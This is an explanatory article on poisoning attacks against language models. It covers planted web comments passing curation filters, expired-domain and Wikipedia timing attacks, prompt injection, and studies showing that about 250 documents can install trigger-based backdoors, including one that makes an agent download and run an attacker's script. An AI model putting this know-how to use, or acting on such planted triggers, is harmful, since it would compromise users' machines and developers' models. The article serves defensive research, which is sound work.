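# Attacks on large language models and generative AI through their data, and what data quality checks catch

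## Where data enters a generative AI system, and who can tamper with it

Generative AI systems produce text, images, code or other content that resembles the material they learned from. The best-known kind is the large language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A chatbot is a large language model with further training and ordinary software around it.

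A generative AI system's behavior depends on data that enters at several points. Before the system is in use, the data includes web pages and worked examples for training, and model files that people download. Once it is in use, the data includes prompts, search results, stored notes and the output of other programs. Different people can write to each of these sources, and an attacker who can write to one can try to change what the system says or does, often without breaking into anyone's computer. Developers check their data, but many of the checks measure quality and may do little against someone who is trying to pass them.

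### From the web to a finished model

Training starts with a crawler, a program that visits web pages in bulk and saves copies. Some developers run their own crawler, and many also use Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. Anyone can put up a web page or post in a forum, so in principle anyone can add data at this stage.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure form for Claude Opus 5, illustrates the mix of training sources. The company trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. The data came from Common Crawl, datasets on the sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face, the company's own crawler, licensed and other private collections, physical texts, other AI models, and users who sent feedback or allowed the company to use their chats. Anthropic collected some of it as late as July 2026, the month it released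 the model.

One person reading 250 words a minute, without sleep, would need more than 50,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens, so software does most of the data curation that turns crawled pages into a training corpus. Curation consists of extraction, which strips out menus and page code, filtering, which drops unwanted pages, and deduplication, which drops repeated text. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic lists deduplication and classification among its cleaning methods.

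Outsiders can check very little of this. The EU's disclosure form covers public and private datasets, scraped data, user data and synthetic data, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the required detail varies by source to protect trade secrets. Anthropic describes the removal of illegal content in one sentence of its form. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group, had expected to find the forms through simple searches, but its post *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that finding them took work.

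Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes next. The model learns to predict text from the whole corpus as the training program gradually adjusts its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Afterwards, a developer can't simply delete a bad page from the model, because the weights don't hold a list of pages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes two ways to remove the influence of particular data: retraining the model, either from scratch or from an earlier saved copy, or updating the weights to approximate its removal.

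Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. The model learns from example answers in supervised fine-tuning, from judgments about which of two answers is better in preference training, and from rewards for its own attempts in reinforcement learning. The datasets are much smaller than those used in pretraining and more carefully prepared, so a developer can inspect them more closely. But developers sometimes collect examples and ratings from large groups of people. Staff, contractors, users who rate answers and other AI models can all contribute data at this stage.

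The developer then either keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, or publishes them as a file. Other people download published files, fine-tune them and publish the results, and anyone along that chain can alter what they pass on. Downloads often contain more than weights, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists tampered weights, malicious adapters (small add-on files that modify a model), manipulated tokenizers (the component that cuts text into tokens) and unsafe loading code. Ordinary security scanning helps with some of these, but finding a behaviour trained into the weights needs other methods. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that application designers treat the model as an untrusted component.

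### What enters during use

Suppose a company builds a financial assistant. It writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that describes the assistant's job and goes in front of every conversation. A user asks about another firm's cash flow. In a step called retrieval, the software fetches documents from a search engine or database and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. The company wrote the system prompt and the user wrote the question, but anyone could have written the documents.

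An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, browsing or sending email. The model produces a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces the next command. Over a long task, the input fills up with web pages, emails, source code and error messages that the person who set the task has never seen. Many systems also keep a memory, which is a set of notes that carries over between sessions, so a sentence that an attacker inserts once can reappear weeks later in an unrelated conversation.

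*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats each kind of input beyond text, such as images or audio, as another place to attack. It describes attackers who put the harmful part of a request inside a picture.

Search results are harder to check than training data. A developer has time to clean a corpus before training begins, but a search result reaches the model moments after the software fetches it. The software can filter results or restrict the sources, but in many applications no person looks at the content first.

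### One sequence of tokens

All of this material reaches the model as one continuous stream of tokens, according to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). The stream holds the system's instructions, the user's question, the retrieved content and the model's own earlier reasoning. Developers label each stretch with a role marker, such as system, user or tool, and train the model to give the roles different authority. The model should use text from a tool as information and never follow it as an instruction. But the markers are part of the stream too, and whether the model respects them depends on how well it has learned to.

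Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection attack, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. A programmer can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's text to the database separately so that the text can never run as a command. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes a similar weakness in the telephone network. Voice and control signals shared a line, so a caller could work the switches by whistling into the handset until a new standard in the 1980s moved the control signals to a separate channel.

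Current language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, writes for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that inside a model there is no "data" and there are no "instructions", only the next token to predict. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely as SQL injection was. A model first converts every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and it uses the same conversion for instructions and for content. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that such a design can't perfectly prevent prompt injection unless something enforces a separation. The proof leaves open how rare developers can make the attacks.

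### Four attacks

Natanzi and Tang point out that "poisoning" is too vague on its own, because people use it for attacks on pretraining data, document stores, tool descriptions, memories and even test sets. The attacks are easier to tell apart by what the attacker controls and when.

In data poisoning, an attacker places content in the training data before training to change how the model behaves. The effect is stored in the model's weights, so it can affect every user. With false retrieved content, the attacker controls a document that the system fetches during use. This does not change the weights, but the model gives a wrong answer because its source is wrong.

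Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the attacker hides the text in content that the model reads while working for someone else. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who needs only to type a prompt meant to make the model break its own safety rules.

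A vendor that wants AI systems to recommend its worthless antivirus program could try three attacks. It could use data poisoning, scattering praise for the program across the web and waiting for the next crawl to collect it. It could plant false retrieved content, such as a fake comparison test that search tools will find today. Or it could use indirect prompt injection, hiding an instruction in that page for any AI system that reads it to install the program. A jailbreak would not help the vendor, because the person typing the prompts is the customer.

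These types of attack sometimes overlap. Natanzi and Tang say a jailbreak can be a type of prompt injection or the goal of one, while Vassilev and colleagues class it as an attack by the system's main user. Attackers can also combine methods. For example, someone could poison training data so that the model drops its safety rules whenever a certain word appears, and anyone who knows the word could then use it as a jailbreak.

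That last case is a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input. The input is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. Other poisoning has no trigger. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) distinguishes targeted attacks, which aim at outputs the attacker chooses, from nontargeted ones, which make the model worse in general.

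Researchers measure the size of a poisoning attack by its poison rate, the share of training documents or of training tokens that the attacker supplied. The two shares can differ a good deal because a long document counts as one document but thousands of tokens. Researchers measure the result of any of these attacks by the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the behaviour the attacker intended occurs. This rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts per case, because an attack that works one time in ten will work at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time.

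The table follows the stages that Natanzi and Tang use, cut down to the ones where data comes in.

| Stage | What the attacker can write to | Attack | Usual check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crawling and curation | Web pages, public datasets | Data poisoning | Filtering, deduplication, records of origin |
| Post-training | Example answers, ratings, shared chats | Data poisoning | Dataset audits, safety tests after training |
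| Model release | Weights, adapters, loading code | Backdoored or malicious files | Signatures, scanning, loading in isolation |
| Retrieval and memory | Documents the system will fetch, notes it will keep | False content, indirect prompt injection | Lists of approved sources, filtering of results |
| Tool use | Web pages, emails, tool output | Indirect prompt injection | Limited permissions, human approval |
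| Prompting | The user's own message | Jailbreak, direct prompt injection | Refusal training, input and output filters |

### Data quality, and why it is a different question

Data quality in the ordinary sense has little to do with attackers. ISO/IEC's international standard *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024) covers, among other characteristics, accuracy (the data is true), completeness (it has no important gaps), consistency (it doesn't contradict itself) and timeliness (it is recent enough for the job). It also covers traceability, which is close to provenance, a record of where data or a model came from and what has been done to it since. The standard's introduction lists incomplete, false or outdated data as typical problems.

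These faults are mostly accidental, such as when a scraper cuts a page in half or two tables use different units. Model collapse, in which models lose variety and accuracy after training on the output of earlier models, is also accidental. Li and colleagues likewise class hallucination, in which a model confidently makes false statements, as mainly a reliability problem rather than a security one.

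An accidental error is not designed to get past a filter, and it often leaves a visible sign such as garbled text, a missing field or an odd value. An attacker who knows that a filter drops garbled pages will write a clean page. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from US, UK, Australian and New Zealand agencies, warns that third-party data may be wrong by mistake or by intent. Its recommendations for poisoned data include anomaly detection, which removes statistically unusual items. This will catch careless poison but is much less effective when the poison resembles the clean data around it, and the guidance acknowledges that subtle edits can look valid to human reviewers.

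The usual measures of quality don't help much either. A poisoned document can be complete, up to date and free of false statements, because its purpose may be to tie a trigger to a behaviour. An attacker with twenty websites can also make them all agree. NSA sensibly suggests trusting some web data only when it appears on many separate sites. This makes an attack more expensive, but it can't distinguish genuine agreement from agreement an attacker has paid for.

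Provenance is the only item on the list that concerns where a text came from rather than how good it looks. The open web offers little provenance information. The NSA notes that crawled pages come with no trusted curator and no original version to compare them against. If a developer has a file's cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the file, which changes if the file does), a match shows that nobody has altered the file since the hash was recorded, but not that the contents were trustworthy to begin with.

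Monitoring the finished system can also miss attacks. NSA's rule of thumb is that abrupt change suggests an attacker, while slow change suggests data drift, the ordinary process by which incoming data comes to differ from the training data. But a backdoor may cause neither kind of change. Li and colleagues describe backdoors as preserving the model's accuracy on clean inputs, so performance figures can stay flat until someone uses the trigger.

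"Data contamination" has two senses. Security writers may mean malicious content in training data. People who test models usually mean what *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) defines as the inadvertent inclusion of test samples in the pretraining corpus, which inflates scores because the model has already seen the questions. This second kind of contamination requires no attacker. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting exact copies of test questions, a standard check, leaves paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions of the answers in the data. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by rewording each copy of a planted text.

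Three numbers describe how well a check works. Recall is the share of bad items it catches, precision is the share of flagged items that are bad, and the false positive rate is the share of good items it flags. When poison is rare, a filter can have high recall and a low false positive rate but very low precision. If 1,000 documents in a corpus of a billion are poisoned, a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 900 of them but also flags about 10 million good documents. Its precision is roughly one in 11,000, and 100 poisoned documents remain in the corpus.

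## How planted text gets from the web into a training corpus

Before a planted passage can change a model, a crawler has to collect the page it is on, and the page has to pass a series of filters. For years, researchers gave these steps little attention. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted that researchers had produced a very large literature by assuming that an attacker could alter the training data and studying the consequences. They tested the assumption and found two cheap ways for an attacker to alter the data.

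### Expired domains and timed edits

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with a caption for each. Anyone who uses such a dataset has to download the images from the original sites, because its makers distribute only the list. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys a lapsed domain controls what later users download from it. In 2023, a buyer could have spent $60 to gain control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two sets of several hundred million images. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released, because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it and some of the domains had already expired.

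Carlini and colleagues bought a few such domains for each dataset they studied, served no images from them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for domains whose owners and images had both changed, and found no sign that anyone had used the attack.

Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when the software copied it. The software worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within half an hour. They estimated that an attacker who timed edits this way could get 6.5% of them into the English snapshot, and up to 25.3% into snapshots in other languages. The team based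 these estimates on edit histories and changed nothing on Wikipedia. The estimates don't account for the bans that someone making thousands of bad edits would face.

In response, the makers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, now provide a cryptographic hash of each image. Carlini and colleagues also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the most popular download tool, so that users can discard every image that has changed. But images also change for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million still matched, so a strict check would discard more than half of the images still online. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

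For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot by a day so editors could undo bad edits first. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness.

Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so an attacker who buys an expired domain can't change the pages already archived for text corpora. But an attacker can still write to a page before the crawler arrives, and then the main remaining obstacle is the curation pipeline.

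### What each filter measures

Suppose the antivirus vendor from the previous section posts a comment under a blog post on laptops, praising its own worthless program in about 40 words of good English. Common Crawl's crawler saves the page's HTML, the code and text that the server sends, without running any scripts. This comment, like most, is part of the HTML, so the crawler saves it along with the blog post.

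Some developers check the page's address first, because this takes almost no computation. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, plus a score for suspicious words in the address. Such lists are meant to remove spam and adult sites. They might well catch the vendor's own website, but the vendor's comment is checked under the blog's address.

The next step is text extraction. Extractors use different rules, so the choice of extractor affects which pages pass the later filters. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) compares three extractors, each followed by the same filters. Of the pages that passed with at least one extractor, 61% passed with only one.

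Rule-based filters then remove pages that don't look like prose. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a typical set of rules for its web corpus, Dolma 3. They drop pages that are very short or very long, have too many symbols or too few letters, repeat themselves, or contain common spam phrases. A final group of rules comes from *MADLAD-400* (2023), which counts a sentence as questionable if, for example, it has under 20 characters or over 500, or if digits, brackets and similar characters make up more than 20% of it. Rules like these can catch price lists and broken code, but the vendor's comment is ordinary prose. Even a clumsy comment would barely change the page's totals, because it is only a few sentences of a longer page.

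A language filter keeps pages in the languages the developer wants. The usual tool, fastText, examines short runs of characters and scores the page for each of 176 languages. RefinedWeb's filter dropped any page whose best score was below 0.65, since such pages usually had no natural text. It also removed around half of the documents because they were not in English. In Dolma 3, the rules and the language filter together cut 252.6 billion pages to 38.8 billion.

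Deduplication brought those down to 9.7 billion. Developers deduplicate because a model learns more per token from text that doesn't repeat. The Dolma 3 team first deleted pages with identical text. They then used MinHash, a method that estimates how much two pages overlap by comparing small samples of hashed text, and kept only the newest page from each group of near-copies. Last, they searched inside pages for repeated stretches of 500 bytes or more and cut most of the copies. The vendor could probably paste the same comment under a thousand blog posts without any of these steps removing it. The blog posts differ, so the pages are not near-copies, and a 40-word comment is only about 250 bytes, too short for the last step to catch.

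The last filter is a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page by how closely it resembles text the developers consider good. For Dolma 3, the good examples were mostly conversations with AI assistants, along with plain-language answers to people's questions, and the bad examples were ordinary web text. The developers ranked the pages in each topic by this score and favored the highest-scoring ones. In one example in *Olmo 3*, the bottom 40% of pages are discarded and the top 5% go into the training data seven times. If the vendor's comment is on one of those top pages, the model will train on it seven times, even though deduplication has already removed the repeats.

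Other developers do much the same. *FLUX* (2026) describes the core design of Common Crawl pipelines as largely homogeneous. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), every filtering decision trades quality against volume, so a developer can't tighten the filters without losing text it wants. Beam's developers sort pages by subject and filter each subject differently, and mathematical pages skip the quality classifier. This is sensible if the aim is to keep technical text that general filters would discard, but poison on those pages then has one fewer check to pass.

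### The odds for one comment

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would get through all this. Their attacker has commenting software but no access to the training pipeline, and does not know which pages a developer will use. They split the probability into three factors:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

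The chance that a planted comment enters a training corpus depends on how likely it is that an attacker can post on a page, that the comment is still present after crawling and text extraction, and that the page then passes the filters.

For the first factor, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4%. For the other two, they took saved pages with comments, replaced real comments with planted ones, and ran the pages through Resiliparse, the extractor used for Dolma 3, and then through the Dolma 3 filters. The planted comments were question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. Extraction kept 71.9% of them. The rule-based filters passed 28.8% of the remaining pages, the language filters passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of the rest, so 5.5% of the pages left after extraction passed all three stages. Removing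 duplicate documents made no difference.

Multiplying the three percentages, 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5%, gives about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues set a target of 250 poisoned documents because earlier experiments found that number sufficient for a backdoor. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker has to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013).

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 190,000 |
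| --- | --- | --- |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,640 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 1,340 |
| Page passes language filters | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes quality classifier | 47.1% | 255 |

The attacker posts only about 6,500 comments across the 190,000 pages, because most of them have no comment section. Choosing pages well would reduce the work further. Many of the pages lost at the language filters are probably in other languages, and an attacker can avoid those. If every page passed those filters and the other rates stayed the same, around 2,600 comments would be enough.

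However, the 3.4% overstates how many pages a stranger could post on, because it counts every page with comments. In a breakdown by platform, Graf and colleagues found forms that need no account on 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%. An attacker limited to those forms would have to go through more than 800,000 pages.

To avoid harming live sites, the team tested posting only on their own installations of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments. The estimate therefore doesn't account for the moderators and spam filters of real sites. It also rests on one open pipeline, and the crawlers and filters of the big AI companies may give quite different numbers.

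Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison is correct, but it applies to an attacker who tries to comment on every page in Common Crawl. The estimate that 250 documents would take a few thousand comments seems more worrying to me, since commenting software can easily post that many.

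### Poison passes about as often as ordinary text

The filters removed most comments, whether planted or natural. They passed 5.5% of planted comments and 7.2% of natural ones, and Graf and colleagues found no significant effect from swapping in the planted comments. As a poison detector, the pipeline has a recall of 94.5% and a false positive rate of 92.8%. If one comment in 1,000 is planted before filtering, about one in 1,300 is planted afterwards.

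This is probably because the filters score whole pages, so a comment's survival depends mostly on the page around it. That would also explain why survival did not rise significantly when the team had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which versions had passed. Even a test comment falsely claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed, with almost 300 times the quality score that its topic required.

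Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, reached a similar conclusion using four other public pipelines and material that opponents of AI have put online. One of their sources was Poison Fountain, a service that lets website owners feed faulty text and code to AI crawlers. Human reviewers found defects, such as broken logic or misused programming functions, in 66.5% of a sample of its code. StarCoder2's code filters passed 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of raw code from GitHub. Of the reviewed samples that passed, 65.2% were defective, so filtering hardly changed the share of defective code. This test assumes that someone uploads the code to a public repository, where StarCoder2's developers would find it.

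The share of Poison Fountain's text that survived filtering ranged from 0.1% in one pipeline to 50.8% in another. Most of the removals came from a rule that most words must contain a letter, and that rule removed genuine technical documentation even more often. The pipelines weren't removing the text for its errors. One quality classifier rated 42.6% of the faulty text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages.

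Formatting could matter far more than content. Zhang and colleagues also studied crawler tarpits, which trap crawlers in endless linked pages of generated nonsense. In one test, ending each paragraph with a full stop raised the share of the nonsense that survived the pipeline of FineWeb, a public training corpus, from 16.4% to 91.9%. They then tried three published poisoning attacks, and the pass rates of the poisoned versions were within 6.4 percentage points of those of the clean ones.

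Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from such tools in Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026, and one tarpit page in FineWeb. They had searched the parts of FineWeb built from two earlier crawls, which had captured 36 pages from that tarpit. About 3% of the tarpit's archived pages pass FineWeb's filters, so they would have expected to find about one. All the pages in Common Crawl came from sites run by the tools' own developers, so this is evidence that such pages can reach a training corpus, but not that many people are planting them.

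### Advertisements and rewriting

Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements does not work as a way to plant text on other people's pages. They examined over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, and 92.9% were empty placeholders, because a script fills the slot only when a browser opens the page. None held a text advertisement. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most of the slots filled, but usually with a frame from another site, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page. The few that contained readable text held automatic topic suggestions or stray code, and nothing written by an advertiser. The study did not cover sponsored articles or other advertising that the site's owner places directly.

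Some developers now have a language model paraphrase web pages into cleaner prose before training, which removes some poison by accident. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed all the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. This removed nearly all of the crude poison. Strings of random characters, meant to teach a model to answer with gibberish, survived in 1.2% of documents, and text meant to teach a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%.

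In the jailbreak examples, the trigger survived rewriting in only 6.7% of documents but the harmful answer survived in 70.0%, so rewriting would usually break the backdoor but leave the harmful text in the corpus. Plain claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3%, since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning and the antivirus vendor doesn't need the exact wording.

### Changes that would target comments

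Graf and colleagues propose that developers either remove comments during extraction or filter them separately from the rest of the page. The first option may be easy to try because Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* documentation already lists a setting for whether comment sections count as main content. But removing comments also discards useful discussion, and the extractor must recognize comment sections on sites with very different layouts.

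A developer could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. These are under 1% of crawled pages on the figures above, so the developer would lose little. An attacker could respond by registering accounts, but that takes more effort.

The third proposal is to compare copies of a page from successive crawls and flag the page if new comments have appeared. This would catch a comment posted years after the discussion ended, but on a busy blog it would also flag every genuine new comment. Carlini and colleagues had already warned that web pages have no normal amount of change to measure against.

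Website owners have their own reasons to block automated comments, and can do so by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post, or using moderation tools that catch repetitive comments. The default WordPress setup that Graf and colleagues tested accepted comments from anyone, so changing that default could protect many pages at once.

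## What poisoned pretraining data does to a model

By the figures in the previous section, a few thousand automated comments could place 250 poisoned documents in a training corpus. Whether that is enough depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. In experiments, 250 documents have reliably taught models to produce gibberish when given a trigger. But the same number failed in all five runs where researchers tried to make an agent execute a malicious command. The version of that attack that worked well took about half a million documents.

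### How training ties a trigger to a payload

In pretraining, a model goes through each document one token at a time. At every position it gives a probability to each token that could come next, and the training program then adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next becomes more likely. The program is trying to reduce the loss, which for a document with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on is

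loss = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to the actual token, given all the tokens before it. A confident, correct prediction adds almost nothing to the loss, and a badly wrong one adds a lot. Each adjustment raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, so the program changes the model little where it already predicts well and much more where it predicts poorly.

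Suppose an attacker plants several hundred documents, each containing ordinary text, then an odd string of characters, then gibberish. The ordinary text differs in each document and doesn't help predict the gibberish, but the odd string is always there. Training therefore adjusts the model to make gibberish more likely after the string. After enough of these adjustments, the string becomes a trigger for the gibberish, which is called the payload.

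Training on clean text does not teach the model to stop producing gibberish after the trigger, because the trigger never occurs in that text. It does penalize gibberish everywhere else, so the model writes normally unless the trigger appears.

This is also a reason to expect the number of poisoned documents to matter more than their share of the corpus. Adding another billion clean tokens lowers that share, but if the trigger never appears in them, the model gets no new examples of different text following the trigger.

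### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this with the largest pretraining runs in any poisoning study to that point. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making good use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

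Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. To measure success, the team took 300 test prompts and compared the perplexity of what the model wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is. A perplexity of 100 means, roughly, that the average token had a probability of 1%. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably broken text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, the increase was over 200 at every model size by the end of training.

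The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the tokens in the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The poison rate fell more than 20-fold between the two, but the result changed little.

Gibberish is an unusually easy payload, so Souly and colleagues also tried a more specific one. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They measured attack success as the share of individual outputs that switched. Runs in which 0.1% to 5% of samples were poisoned reached similar success rates after the same number of poisoned samples. Each poisoned sample had less effect when many were packed into one batch, the group of texts that the program processes before each adjustment to the model. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number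 of separate adjustments to learn the behavior. The backdoor barely affected ordinary performance, and one backdoored model scored within a point of the clean one on eight standard tests.

The pattern held in fine-tuning too. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fitted this formula to the results, where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

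attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The team warns that small changes in the data would have produced a different equation, so its exact form means little. The learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each training step, mattered more than the amount of clean data. When the team taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

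These results are good evidence against the older assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, but they don't show that 250 poisoned documents are enough at any scale. Claude Opus 5 was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, at least 38 times as many as the largest model in these experiments.

### What later training removes

Developers train a model further after pretraining, so a backdoor also has to survive that training. Souly and colleagues found that more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poison, although every version of the backdoor worked almost perfectly at first. When they put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, the success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples.

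They also imitated safety training by giving backdoored models German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with at least 100 its success rate was below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 examples brought the rate almost to zero. This test favors the defender because the clean examples directly corrected the payload, and a developer who doesn't know a backdoor exists would not know what to correct.

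Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had already tried more ordinary post-training. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison, and then turned them into chatbots with clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They tested four attacks:

| Attack | Trigger | After clean post-training |
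| --- | --- | --- |
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of outputs |
| Repeat the user's prompt, to leak private text | Yes | Persisted; above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than a handwritten extraction prompt did on clean models |
| Answer harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
| Favor one product or false fact over another | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |

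The jailbreak backdoor still had some effect. With the trigger present, the models often produced incoherent text instead of a harmful answer. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the more complicated behavior.

The gibberish attack also survived post-training at a poison rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens. That is a little more than twice the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, so a gibberish backdoor of roughly that size could plausibly survive in a finished chatbot.

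### From gibberish to commands

An attacker can do much more with an agent that runs commands than make it produce gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it on the user's machine. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so one memorized command gives lasting and flexible access.

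The team trained three models with the design of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. It pretrained all three from scratch on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public web corpus, and added poisoned data only at this stage. The team then post-trained the models on clean data to act as command-line agents, which carry out plain-English requests by typing commands. This post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

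The team compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations were invented chats in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations stated the rule in ordinary prose. One was a note attached to a code change, stating that files at a certain location now set off the command, as if this were a routine installation step. The team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the documents and varied their topics and styles so that the model trained on them would learn the rule rather than one particular wording.

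They also compared two triggers. One was a run of unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could appear in the normal work of anyone whose machine has a folder with that name, so the attacker would not need to do anything more after the poisoning.

With each trigger, the team gave the finished agents about 1,000 requests and let them try each one 32 times. An attempt counted as a success if the output contained the attacker's command. The results for declarations at 0.1% of tokens, averaged over three training runs, were:

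| Trigger | Parameters | Success per attempt | Success within 32 attempts | Range across the three runs (32 attempts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% |
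| Rare | 4 billion | 1.8% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% |

Hu and colleagues lead with the 32-attempt figure because a deployed agent serves many users and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker who doesn't care which machine gets hit, but the per-attempt figure is more informative for one user making one request. Success also depends heavily on the request. If every attempt had the same 1.8% chance, the attack would succeed at least once in 32 tries on about 44% of requests, but it did so on only 10.5%. The backdoor seems to work fairly often on a few requests and hardly ever on the others.

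Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the attack's average success rate within 32 attempts was 30.2% right after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the agent's chat format. The rate rose to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to act as an agent and so gave it a way to use the rule it had already learned. It was 92.7% at the end of post-training.

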